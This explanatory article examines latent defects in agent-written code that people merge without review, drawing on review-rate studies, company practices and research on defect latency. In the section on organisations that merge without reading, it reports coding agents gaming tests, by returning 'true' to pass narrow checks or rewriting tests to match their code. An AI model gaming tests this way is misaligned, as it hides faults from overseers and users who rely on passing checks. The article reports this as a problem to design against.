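# Measuring latent defects in agent-written code that humans no longer review

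## What is a latent defect, and who has stopped reviewing agent-written code?

A latent defect is a fault in accepted code that nobody has found and that has not yet caused a failure anyone noticed. Every large program contains some. They matter more now because coding agents write much of the code that reaches users, and in many teams nobody reads that code closely before it does. Coding agents are AI systems that edit a project's files, run its tests and submit changes with little human input.

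In an invented example, a parking app charges its customers a daily fee at midnight. On 7 April an engineer asks a coding agent to rewrite the job that collects the money. The agent writes a program that runs every hour and charges any customer whose last payment is at least 24 hours old. It adds tests, all with dates in spring, and they pass. It then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that people can inspect before the project accepts them. The engineer sees that the tests pass and merges the PR into the project's main code without anyone inspecting it. The job runs correctly for almost seven months. On 1 November the clocks go back, the day lasts 25 hours, and at 11 p.m. the job charges every customer a second time that day. A customer going through a bank statement complains on 12 November, and the team corrects the code on 16 November.

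Engineers call a mistake in the code a fault and the wrong behaviour it causes a failure. Here the fault is the assumption that a day has 24 hours, which led to the second charge, the failure. The defect was latent in the app from 7 April until 12 November, including the last eleven days, when the failure had happened but nobody knew.

Code review, in which someone other than the author examines a change before it is merged, might have caught the fault on the first day. Static analysis might also have caught it. Static analysis tools inspect code without running it, looking for patterns linked to faults or poor structure, and some warn about date arithmetic that ignores time zones.

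Suppose the agent had also pasted its 24-hour rule into three files when one shared function would have done. Customers wouldn't see the duplication. The double charge comes from a functional defect, meaning that the software does the wrong thing. The three copies are a maintainability defect, meaning that they make later changes slower or riskier. Programmers call such shortcuts technical debt. If an engineer repaired one copy in November and missed the other two, the refund page and the billing page would start to apply different rules.

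Functional and maintainability defects can both stay latent, for different reasons. A functional defect goes unnoticed until something triggers it, or does its damage where nobody is looking. Ordinary use doesn't trigger a maintainability defect. It causes problems when somebody edits the code, and then it looks like a slow task or a new bug, which is recorded as starting with that edit and attributed to whoever made it.

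Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a latent defect in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. A type mismatch (a value of one type where the program expected another) was silently wiping a cache of encryption keys. An AI reviewer found it by chance while checking a change to nearby code.

### The dates in a defect's life

The agent's change introduced the parking fault on 7 April. The fault became able to cause a failure on 1 November, somebody found it on 12 November, and the team fixed it on 16 November. Defect latency is the time from introduction to discovery, here 219 days. The time from discovery to fix, here four days, is a separate quantity that depends mostly on how busy the team is.

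The second date limits what monitoring can do. Before 1 November, no dashboard or error log could have revealed this fault because nothing had gone wrong, though someone reading the code could have seen it in April. Researchers rarely know the second date, and they have to infer the first by tracing the repaired lines back through the project's history.

Every study also ends while some defects are still hidden. Here are five invented changes in a study that ends on 31 December.

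| Change | Author | Merged | Defect found | What the study knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | agent | 1 July | 1 September | found after 2 months |
| B | agent | 1 August | 1 November | found after 3 months |
| C | agent | 1 August | not yet | nothing found in 5 months |
| D | human | 1 January | 1 May | found after 4 months |
| E | human | 1 July | not yet | nothing found in 6 months |

Changes C and E are right-censored, meaning that observation ended before anyone found a defect in them. If they hold a defect, its latency is known only to be longer than five or six months. Leaving them out gives an average latency of three months from the three discoveries, which is too short because C and E have each already gone longer than that. Counting them as clean is also a mistake, because they may hold a defect that will appear only when the clocks change.

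Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who outlive a study, counts the time that censored cases were under observation. The three agent changes spent ten months under observation (2 + 3 + 5) and produced two discoveries, or 0.2 a month. The two human changes also spent ten months (4 + 6) and produced one, or 0.1 a month. The ratio of the agent rate to the human rate is the hazard ratio (HR), here 2. This means that among changes with no defect found so far, one is twice as likely to be found at any moment in an agent's change as in a human's. Five changes are too few to prove anything, and the calculation assumes that the rates stay constant over time.

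Even with thousands of changes, a ratio of 2 could mean either that the agent's code contains more defects or that people are searching it harder. If they search it less, the ratio falls regardless of how many defects the code contains.

### How much do people still read?

In 2026 LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer and so has an interest in the answers, sponsored the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

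In the same survey, however, about 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Both figures can be true, since an agent and a person can review the same change, but they don't show how thoroughly the person reviews it. In the survey, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

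On GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, researchers can count reviews in public projects without relying on developers' accounts of their own habits. The usual measure is the no-review rate, the share of a project's merged PRs that received no code review. Estimates for agent PRs differ widely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of merged agent PRs had no human review in mid-2025, but that the share had dropped to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human PRs. Amplifying, an index of agent activity still in preview, found no human reviewer on 54.5% of merged agent PRs in July and August 2026. Its sample was only 268 PRs, from projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. The rate also varied widely by agent, with people reviewing 79.5% of the PRs from GitHub Copilot and 32% of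 those from OpenAI's Codex.

How much agent-written code goes unreviewed depends heavily on who counts as a reviewer. In *3100 Opinions*, the developer who invoked the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of agent PRs, while 21.5% of human PRs had no reader more independent than that. Agent PRs look better supervised than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but worse supervised if the developer counts as the author. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) also considers reviews by agents. In the projects it compared, 71% of agent PRs had some review, but agents were the only reviewers in 58% of those, so roughly 30% of agent PRs had any recorded human review. The true share is probably higher, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record.

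Evidence that reviewers engaged with the code is even rarer. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually inspected 364 merged agent PRs and found no exchange of feedback and no reviewer corrections in 79.1% of them. Of the 167 Codex PRs, one showed visible human intervention. By contrast, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers five repositories where another account reviewed or commented on 89% of agent PRs and 95% of human PRs. Nearly all of those agent PRs came from Devin, and the maintainers merged only 41% of them. Some projects, then, still check agents' work closely. A 14% no-review rate for public code as a whole is hard to accept without a definition of "no review".

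Code review at private companies is harder to observe. *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), from Faros, a firm that sells engineering analytics, draws on records from 22,000 developers. As teams moved from their lowest to their highest use of AI, PRs merged with no review by human or machine rose by 31.3% relative to a starting level that Faros does not give. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the PRs in the data, so the increase mostly reflects people submitting code that AI had helped them write.

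### Organisations that merge without reading

A few teams have stopped human code review as a matter of policy and explained why. The strictest policy is at StrongDM, which makes security software. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the rules that humans must not write code and must not review it. Willison (2026), an independent programmer and commentator, places the team at the level of AI adoption that the writer Dan Shapiro calls the "Dark Factory", after factories that run unlit because robots do not need to see.

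McCarthy recounts that the StrongDM team's agents soon learned to pass narrow tests with code that just returned "true". An agent can also rewrite a test stored beside the code to match whatever the code does. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user should be able to accomplish from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judges what fraction of the observed runs would satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team also built working imitations of the outside services its software depends on, such as Slack and Jira.

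OpenAI's version is more permissive. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product of about a million lines, all written by Codex over five months. The project started with three engineers and produced roughly 1,500 merged PRs. People there "may review pull requests, but aren't required to". Agents do nearly all the reviewing and often merge their own PRs.

The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts changes by risk. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt), Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, AI reviewers examine every PR, and an automatic classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Some files always need a person's approval. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team member Cat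 Wu says a named owner still reviews every change to the core by hand, while AI fully reviews more and more of the outer layers. Similarly, CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review.

### The case for not reading

People who hold this view point to the volume of code. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). At ten minutes each, reading 30,000 changes a day would take 5,000 hours, the full working day of 625 people. A company can run more tests and automated reviews by adding computing power, but it needs more people to read more changes, and people skim when they are tired.

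They also think that human reading was always a rough check. Wang calls whether a human read the code an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. A person's hour is better spent on a change to the permissions system than on another routine adjustment to a settings page. An automated reviewer can also improve measurably. Wu explains that when a PR causes an incident, the team adds it to a test set that every later version of the reviewer has to pass.

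The last part of the case is economic. In Lopopolo's words, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". If an agent can repair or rewrite a component overnight, it is not worth holding up a hundred good changes to stop one bad one. Lopopolo grants that this approach would be irresponsible in a team that produced code slowly. The same reasoning covers technical debt, which Lopopolo likens to a high-interest loan. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor agent code. Now background agents look for it continuously and submit small repairs, most of which a person can check in under a minute.

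Few of the advocates say you can stop reading code and change nothing else. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, concedes that it "isn't safe to stop reading code", but adopts a rule of not reading it anyway, to force the building of better tests, guardrails and monitoring. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, no longer reads code except in truly critical systems.

The best outcome figure on this side comes from Wang. Between June and September, merged PRs to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert (undo after merging) fell by more than 40%. This is real evidence against an immediate collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about latent defects. The post appeared on 15 October, so a change merged in September had been in use for about six weeks at most. The change in the parking example would have counted as a success six weeks after its merge,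 in the middle of May. Somebody also has to notice a problem before the team can revert a change or make even an easy correction, and correcting the code does not refund the customers.

The reviewer's test set has a related gap because it comes from faults that surfaced. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is the same model as the author and so may share its blind spots. In paddo's own logs, a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. These are one developer's records, and nothing indicates that the 51 changes were typical, but they show that the first model can miss many serious bugs. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody at OpenAI yet knows how the structure of a wholly agent-written system holds up over years.

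It is also unsettled who is responsible for the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules invert the way responsibility for software is assigned, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. LeadDev's respondents were divided over who is accountable for code that one agent writes, another reviews and a machine merges, with 48% choosing the person who requested the change.

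### What disappears along with review

Wang lists two jobs for code review: finding problems before they ship, and spreading an understanding of the code through the team. Review also records defects, mostly by accident. Each comment that points out a fault is dated, tied to particular lines, and made almost as soon as the defect is introduced. A team that stops reviewing code therefore loses data about its defects as well as a way to catch them.

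When a team stops reviewing code, its recorded defects can fall while its latent defects rise. Suppose 100 changes contain 20 defects. Reviewers find 12 before the merge, and users find half of the remaining 8 within six months, so the team has 16 defects on record and 4 still hidden. If the team removes the reviewers and doesn't replace them, all 20 defects go into the product. Users again find half within six months, which leaves 10 on record and 10 hidden. A manager who saw only the record would conclude that the agent was getting better, because recorded defects fell from 16 to 10, even though latent defects rose from 4 to 10.

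Automated reviewers also leave records, which can fill part of the gap, but those records miss whatever the reviewers miss. The other obvious substitute is to count escaped defects, the ones that reach production, over a long enough period. In the LeadDev survey, 22% said their organisations count escaped defects, and 24% said theirs track no code review metrics.

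## What does human review catch, and does skipping it show up later?

Reviewers mostly catch code that works but will be hard to maintain. Depending on the study, about one in seven to one in three of their findings are faults that could make the program misbehave. A team that stops reviewing therefore loses some protection against functional defects and more against maintainability defects. It is much harder to establish whether that loss leads to failures later.

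### What reviewers find

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 findings from nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software, and 371 from 23 student reviews. They counted anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality. They separated functional defects from "evolvability" defects, which resemble maintainability defects but include breaches of coding standards. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students' concerned evolvability. Just over half of the company's evolvability defects were about structure, such as functionality in the wrong place, and about a third were about documentation, such as uninformative names.

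The programmers in both groups had tested their code before review and so had already removed some of the functional defects. The same is usually true of agent code, because the agent has run the tests.

Review findings matter only if somebody acts on them, so Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, compared the code that authors submitted with the code that projects finally accepted. Of more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, they found that only ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules, reviewed every change. They classified over 1,400 changes that authors made during review. Maintainability changes made up 69% of those in GROMACS, and 75% and 81% in two samples from ConQAT. Edits to code comments were the most common kind of change.

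In GROMACS, authors and reviewers agreed to drop 35% of the reviewers' suggestions, and more than half of the tasks went through review without any change to the code. But between 10% and 22% of the changes in the three samples answered no written comment, so counting review comments misses part of the benefit of review. ConQAT's developers explained that these changes were almost all the author's own second thoughts, and they occurred only in tasks where a reviewer had also asked for something.

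Reviewers expect to find more bugs than they do. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft by observing and interviewing 17 developers, classifying 570 review comments, and surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers. In each surveyed group, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned a defect. Most of those 78 pointed out simple logic errors, such as a case the author had not considered, and five were about security. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites work by Czerwonka and colleagues that found a similar share, 15%, at Microsoft.

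Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to how well reviewers understand the change. Programmers rated finding defects as the review goal that requires the most understanding of a change, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review. When the written description wasn't enough, reviewers often talked to the author in person. This helps less with an agent's PR if the engineer who requested the change hasn't read it either.

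These percentages don't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. A reviewer who makes twenty comments about naming and one about a bug that charges customers twice has still caught the bug. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate by Boehm and Basili that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects, but such a figure depends on knowing how many defects the reviewers missed. Some of the defects that reviewers catch could also be found without a person. According to a classification of review findings from seven open-source projects, quoted in the blog post *What are code reviews really good for?*, tools could accurately detect 38% of the defects.

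### Do poorly reviewed components fail more often?

If review stops defects, the parts of a program that receive less of it should have more defects after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tested this in three open-source projects: Qt (an application framework), VTK (3D graphics) and ITK (image analysis). They treated each directory as a component and calculated its review coverage, the share of its changes with a recorded review. They also counted its post-release defects, the faults developers fixed within six months of the release. They then used a regression to estimate how coverage related to defects, controlling for factors such as a component's size, its earlier defects and the number of people who had made only a few of its changes.

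Components with higher review coverage had fewer defects in Qt 5.0.0 and in VTK. In Qt 5.1.0 and ITK, coverage did not significantly explain defect counts. The researchers estimate that a typical component of Qt 5.0.0 will have at least one post-release defect if coverage falls below 60%, and at least two if it falls below 6%. For VTK, the threshold for one defect is 29%. These thresholds are less firm than they look because the researchers rounded every positive fraction up, counting a prediction of 0.1 defects as one defect.

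The counts in the paper also allow a cruder comparison, which ignores size and everything else about the components.

| Release | Fully reviewed components with a defect | Other components with a defect | Coverage significant in the regression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) | yes |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) | no |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) | yes |
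| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) | no |

The raw comparison and the regression give different results. In Qt 5.1.0, components that were not fully reviewed were three times as likely to have a defect, but the regression found no significant link between review coverage and defects. In Qt 5.0.0, the regression found a link even though the raw difference was small. ITK's fully reviewed components were more likely to have defects than the rest, perhaps because developers had worked on them more. VTK had only 15 defective components, which is very few to fit a model to.

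The nine components of QtSerialPort were among the most defect-prone in Qt 5.0.0, and none had more than 10% of its changes reviewed. Developers had begun the work in an experimental area with lax rules, before Qt adopted its review tool. The code was also new, so it may have had more defects for that reason alone.

The way people reviewed changes predicted defects more consistently than whether they reviewed them. Among components with full review coverage, those where reviewers approved more changes without discussion had more defects in both Qt releases and in ITK. (VTK had too few such components to test.) In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicts five additional defects in components where authors alone approved at least 84% of the changes. Hasty review (more than 200 lines an hour) was significantly linked to defects only in Qt 5.1.0. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*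 (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the study, also reports a significant link between reviewers' expertise and quality.

These links did not hold up well when other researchers checked them. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the Qt data and applied the same method to several releases of Google's Chrome browser. Removing every review measure from the model reduced the share of defect variation it explained only from 62% to 61% in Qt 5.0 and from 66% to 64% in Qt 5.1. The length of review discussions mattered in Qt but not in Chrome. The team then fitted a Bayesian network, a model that maps which variables depend directly on which others, and found no direct link between review and later defects. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and such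 files went on to have more.

This is good evidence that review records add little to a forecast of which components will fail, but weaker evidence that review does nothing. About 90% of Qt's components had every change reviewed, which leaves little variation in coverage that could explain differences in defects. Poor review may also have caused some of the earlier defects, in which case controlling for those defects hides part of review's effect.

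The six-month window can also miss defects. Nobody found the fault in the parking app's component with the 24-hour rule until 219 days after the merge in April. If the app had been released right after the merge, the window would have closed before then, and the component would have counted as free of defects.

### Do projects that skip review pay for it later?

All of those studies concern code that people wrote. The most direct evidence on agent code comes from Xia and Miller's *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026). They followed public GitHub projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and studied, in two stages, why agent code lasted better in some projects than in others.

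The first stage of the analysis compared how soon lines added by agents and by humans were changed or removed within each project. This gave one hazard ratio per project, above 1 where agent lines were changed or removed sooner. Excluding five projects with too little data left 177.

The second stage was a regression that tested whether six project traits could explain the differences among the 177 ratios, with more weight given to projects whose ratios were more precise. This is called a meta-regression because it treats each project as a small study.

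| Project trait | Effect the researchers expected on the ratio | Estimated multiplier (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No-review rate | higher | 1.75 (1.01 to 3.04) |
| Technical debt | higher | 1.47 (0.92 to 2.36) |
| Tests as a share of changed files | lower | 1.90 (0.85 to 4.26) |
| Agents' share of changed lines | higher | 0.73 (0.40 to 1.34) |
| Source code as a share of agents' changes | higher | 0.72 (0.46 to 1.13) |
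| Number of contributors | lower | 1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) |

The multiplier of 1.75 compares a project that reviews none of its merged PRs with one that reviews them all. Because effects in the model multiply, each increase of 10 percentage points in the no-review rate multiplies the ratio by 1.75^0.1, or 1.058, an increase of about 6%. If a project with a no-review rate of 20% has a ratio of 1.20, the model predicts 1.50 for an otherwise similar project with a rate of 60%, because four steps multiply the ratio by about 1.25. The confidence interval corresponds to an increase of between 0.1% and 12% per step.

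The no-review rate was the only trait with a significant effect. Xia and Miller chose the six traits after exploring the data, partly with a procedure that keeps the variables that best predict the outcome. Choosing traits this way makes a result just inside the 5% threshold less convincing. Together, the six traits explain only 6% of the variation between projects in how long agent code lasts.

The outcome also counts every change to a line, not just bug fixes, so renaming a variable or extending a feature adds as much to it as repairing a bug. Across the whole dataset, bug fixes had changed about 4% of agent lines 180 days after merge, while about 24% of agent lines had been altered or removed for any reason by the end of the study. Beller and colleagues' findings suggest another explanation for the ratio of 1.75. If about three-quarters of the changes that reviewers prompt are to names,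 comments and structure, a project that reviews code does this tidying before the merge, when changes aren't yet counted. A project that doesn't review may do it afterwards, when every tidied line counts as a change. If agent code needs more tidying than human code, the ratio would rise even if there were no additional bugs.

The no-review rate also doesn't isolate agents' work, because it covers all merged PRs. A project whose members review every agent PR but merge each other's PRs without review would have a high rate.

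One of the paper's supporting claims conflicts with its own results. Xia and Miller write that technical debt and limited test infrastructure have non-significant effects in the same direction as the no-review rate, which suggests to them that weaker safeguards go with a greater burden. The estimate for technical debt fits this claim, but the estimate for tests is 1.90, so projects with a larger share of test files among their changes had higher ratios, the opposite of what the paper claims. The estimates for agents' share of changed lines and for the source-code share were also on the opposite side of 1 from what the researchers expected. Each of these estimates is too imprecise to establish anything individually, but together they don't form the coherent pattern that the paper describes.

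Another problem is that projects choose their own review practice. Comparing agent lines with human lines in the same project cancels out anything that makes all of its code change quickly, but not what affects agent code alone. Suppose a developer working alone writes the core of a program by hand, has an agent build experimental features around it, and reviews nothing. The agent's lines will disappear sooner because they were experiments, and review would not have prevented that. Causation could also run the other way, if maintainers swamped with repairs to agent code stop reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the effect of agents on a project depends on the expertise of its people and how they organise review. If so, a high no-review rate usually comes with other habits that affect the outcome.

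Comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes within one team has the opposite bias. The Claude Code team, for instance, sends its riskier changes to human reviewers, so the changes nobody reads are the least likely to fail. A simple comparison there would make skipping review look harmless or even beneficial.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looks for signs that lenient review at one company let defective AI-written code through, using new-feature PRs as a placebo because defects should not cause them. In the seven days after merging a PR labelled as AI-written, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug-fix PR than after merging other PRs, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new-feature PR. The study's direct estimate of the excess of fixes over features is 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, and neither differs significantly from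 zero. The additional fixes therefore reflect a general rise in activity rather than a specific rise in repairs. However, two weeks is too short to reveal most latent defects, and the study counts only fixes by the original author.

### Assigning review at random

A randomised trial would separate the effect of review from the effects of other differences between projects that review code and projects that don't. After an agent's change passed its tests, the team would randomly assign it either to be reviewed by a person or to be merged unread. The two groups would then be alike on average in difficulty, risk and any factors nobody recorded. The team would trace each defect found over the next year or more to the change that introduced it, and compare the groups. No trial of this kind appears to have been published. Experiments on code review have tended to vary how people review, such as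 whether they read the tests first, and to stop when the review is over.

The hard part would be finding defects equally well in the reviewed and unreviewed groups. Someone who reviewed a change knows the code and may recognise its faults sooner when something breaks, while defects in unread code may stay hidden longer, which would make skipping review look less harmful than it is. To correct for this, auditors could read a random sample from each group at the end without knowing which changes had been reviewed. It would also be safer to assign whole components, rather than individual changes, to one group or the other, because a duplicated function that the team merged unread may cause a bug in a later change that somebody did review. Since most review findings concern maintainability, the trial should record how long later edits take as well as how often the software fails.

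A large company could run a trial big enough to measure how many defects review prevents. Suppose 4% of unread changes are found to contain a defect within a year. If review halved that rate, a trial that assigned changes individually would need about 1,100 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If review prevented only a quarter of the defects, the trial would need about 5,300 in each group, and more if it assigned whole components. Reading 5,300 changes at ten minutes each would take nearly 900 hours. At the rate Anthropic was merging changes in September, the trial could enrol enough of them in a day, but the result would still take a year.

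Few companies would agree to leave changes to their payment system unread for an experiment. A team that already merges most of its changes unread could more easily run one by having people review a random sample of those changes. No change would get less scrutiny than it does now, and the team would learn what review adds for the changes it has decided not to read.

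## How long do defects stay hidden?

Many defects are found within days of the change that introduced them, while others stay hidden for months or years. Published medians range from 5 to 438 days. Much of that spread comes from how researchers date a defect and which defects they include, so the medians are hard to interpret without knowing the methods used.

### Tracing a fix back to its origin

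Researchers usually know when a team fixed a defect, because the fix is a commit, a dated set of changes saved in the project's history. They rarely have a record of when the defect entered the code. The standard way to work this out is the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It relies on Git, the most common tool for storing a project's history, which can show which commit last changed each line of a file.

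Suppose the parking app decides whom to charge with a single line, which checks whether 24 hours have passed since the customer's last payment. Suppose also that a developer renamed a variable in that line on 20 June. SZZ would then work like this:

1. Find the fix. The commit of 16 November mentions the number of the customer's bug report.
2. List the old lines that the fix deleted or rewrote. Here there is one, the 24-hour check.
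3. Look up which earlier commit last changed that line.
4. Discard impossible candidates, such as commits made after the bug report, and treat what is left as the origin.

Without the renaming, step 3 identifies the agent's commit of 7 April and gives the correct latency of 219 days. With the renaming, it identifies the commit of 20 June, which shortens the measured latency to 145 days and wrongly attributes the defect to the developer who made that change. Later versions of the algorithm try to ignore comments, spacing and simple restructuring, with partial success.

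SZZ can go wrong in other ways. A fix that only adds lines, such as a new check for long days, leaves no old line to trace. If a fix also tidies nearby code, SZZ flags commits that didn't introduce the defect, some of them much older than the defect itself. A workaround that hides the problem without repairing it will probably lead SZZ to the wrong commit, as Keller, Meyers and Meneely point out in *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023).

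Their study started with 44,102 reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software (running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until one makes it crash or hang). The team could date both the origin and the fix of only about 8,000 bugs. Some of the other reports were failed builds or had no recorded fix, but the largest group, about 16,000 reports, was excluded because the team couldn't identify which commit was the fix.

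The missing bugs are unlikely to be a random selection. When no commit mentioned the bug report's number, Keller and colleagues looked for one that changed a function involved in the crash, which doesn't work if the fault is elsewhere. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) studied 6,946 fixed Linux kernel bugs and found that 10.3% of the fixes were outside the directory where the crash occurred. Those bugs took a median of 55 days to fix, compared with 33 for the rest. At least 4.1% of all the fixes repaired an earlier fix. If the earlier fix was incomplete, part of the bug remained after it, so a lifespan measured only up to that fix is too short.

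### Running a new test on old code

The alternative is to date the defect by the code's behaviour instead of its text, which is what SZZ uses. This means running a test that fails on the faulty code against older and older versions until it stops failing. A test that simulates a 25-hour day would fail on every version of the parking app back to 7 April, regardless of any renaming since.

This method only works if the test can run on the old version. If a developer had moved the charging rule into a new function in June, a test that calls that function couldn't run on the code from May, and the fault would seem to have begun in June. In *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories*, Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer (2025) dated faults in 16 Java and Python projects by the oldest version in which a test could reproduce them. They acknowledge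 that this systematically underestimates how long faults last.

Even so, the method found far more coexisting faults than the two bug collections had recorded. Both collections mostly list one fault for each faulty version, but when Callaghan and colleagues re-ran the tests, only 15 of the 330 Java versions had a single fault, and most versions in both collections had between 3 and 10. Versions of pandas, a Python library for data analysis, averaged 48.5 faults. The count often jumped after a large change to the code. They conclude that large changes introduce many faults at once, but concede that a large change can also stop newer tests from reproducing faults in earlier versions.

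### Why one study finds 324 days and another finds five

Two studies of OSS-Fuzz appear to contradict each other. Keller and colleagues found a median bug lifespan of 324 days. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs and found a median time to detection of five days. The median was 4.8 days after excluding hard-to-reproduce bugs and bugs so frequent that they blocked further fuzzing.

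Keller's team measured the time until a defect was fixed, while Ding and Le Goues measured the time until it was reported. This explains very little of the difference, because the median time from report to fix was only 2 days in the first study and 5.3 days in the second.

The date chosen for a defect's introduction matters much more. When OSS-Fuzz finds a crash, it identifies a range of commits in which the crash first became possible, and Ding and Le Goues used the end of that range as the introduction date. OSS-Fuzz can only test versions it has built, so it can't date a bug to before the project began using the service. Keller's team instead used SZZ to search each project's whole history. Of the bugs they traced, 47% were already in the code when the project started fuzzing.

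Suppose a developer introduces a fault on 1 January 2021. The project joins OSS-Fuzz on 1 December, the fuzzer reports the crash on 6 December, and the developer fixes it on 8 December. Keller's method gives a lifespan of 341 days, and the other method gives a time to detection of five days. The defect latency, from introduction to discovery, is 339 days.

The five-day figure therefore describes how fast a running fuzzer catches a crash it can already trigger. It is the more relevant of the two figures for a team that fuzzes its code from the start, but only for the kinds of bug that fuzzers find. The parking app charged people twice without crashing, so an ordinary fuzzer would have missed the bug. Detection also took longer for bugs that were hard to reproduce, with a median of 34 days against 4 for the rest.

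Security bugs found by any means seem to last longer than those found by fuzzers. Keller and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Li and Paxson, in which half of the projects had a median lifespan of 438 days or more for security bugs. Keller and colleagues report an equivalent figure of 303.5 days for fuzzer-found bugs, and infer that fuzzing has shortened bugs' lifespans. The comparison is loose because the projects and the types of bug differ. Ding and Le Goues cite an earlier median of 781 days for buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. Fuzzers are good at finding those, so the comparison with 438 days may understate the benefit of fuzzing.

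### Faults that nobody could have found yet

A defect can stay hidden for a long time because nobody searched well enough or because the search methods available could not have found it. In *SyzRetrospector*, Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian (2024) distinguished these cases for bugs found by syzbot, Google's system, which has fuzzed the Linux kernel continuously since 2017. For each bug, they rebuilt the kernel and fuzzer from earlier dates and checked whether the fuzzer could trigger the bug. They used a binary search over those dates to find the change that first made the bug findable.

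Across 559 bugs, syzbot could not have found the bug for a mean of 331 days, then missed it for a mean of 74 days after it became possible to find. A few very old bugs can raise these means, so they are not directly comparable with the medians above. The first delay is an underestimate for the oldest bugs because it is counted only from when syzbot started running. In a manual check of 50 results, 44 were correct.

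A memory leak in a little-used file system shows how the first delay arises. The leak entered the kernel in August 2014, but syzbot had no instructions for operating that file system until September 2020. It found the leak 57 days after getting them. The leak may have been exploitable throughout those six years.

Some bugs become visible only after the kernel changes. One bug in USB device handling had existed since February 2015, but it only made certain requests fail silently. In May 2021 a developer added a warning for that situation, and syzbot reported the bug two days later. A bug in a joystick driver became visible only after developers changed how an unrelated file system used memory.

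The two delays need different remedies. Bursey and colleagues found almost no correlation between them, and estimate that doubling the number of virtual machines would cut the second delay from 74 days to about 50. More computing power would shorten the first much less, because it depends on somebody writing new instructions, adding a check or fixing another bug that stands in the way. Bursey and colleagues also had to leave out bugs they couldn't reproduce quickly, so the true second delay is probably longer than 74 days.

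Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis (2025), in *Latent Mutants*, studied the same process with planted faults. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, such as "less than" turned into "less than or equal to". The researchers created 131,308 mutants from old versions of 13 Java projects and kept those that the tests at the time failed to catch. They then carried each one forward through the project's real history, re-running the tests whenever the file changed.

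Of the 10,383 mutants in the main analysis, later tests caught 364 (3.5%) within a year. Developers deleted or overwrote another 47.8% before any test caught them, and the remaining 48.7% were still in the code, undetected. Some of these may be harmless, since a small change to the code doesn't always alter what the program does.

In 91.7% of the discovered cases, nobody had changed the faulty line in the meantime. Sohn and colleagues attribute these discoveries to changes in other code that the line depends on. New tests written during the same period could also have exposed the defects, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, work elsewhere in the project exposed an old fault, so a team that looked only at its latest commit would have blamed the wrong change.

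Among the mutants that tests exposed within a year, the median time to exposure was 51 days and the mean was 104. Without the one-year limit, the median rises to 243 days and the mean to 425, because about 43% of the mutants that tests eventually exposed took longer than a year.

### Early discoveries and a long tail

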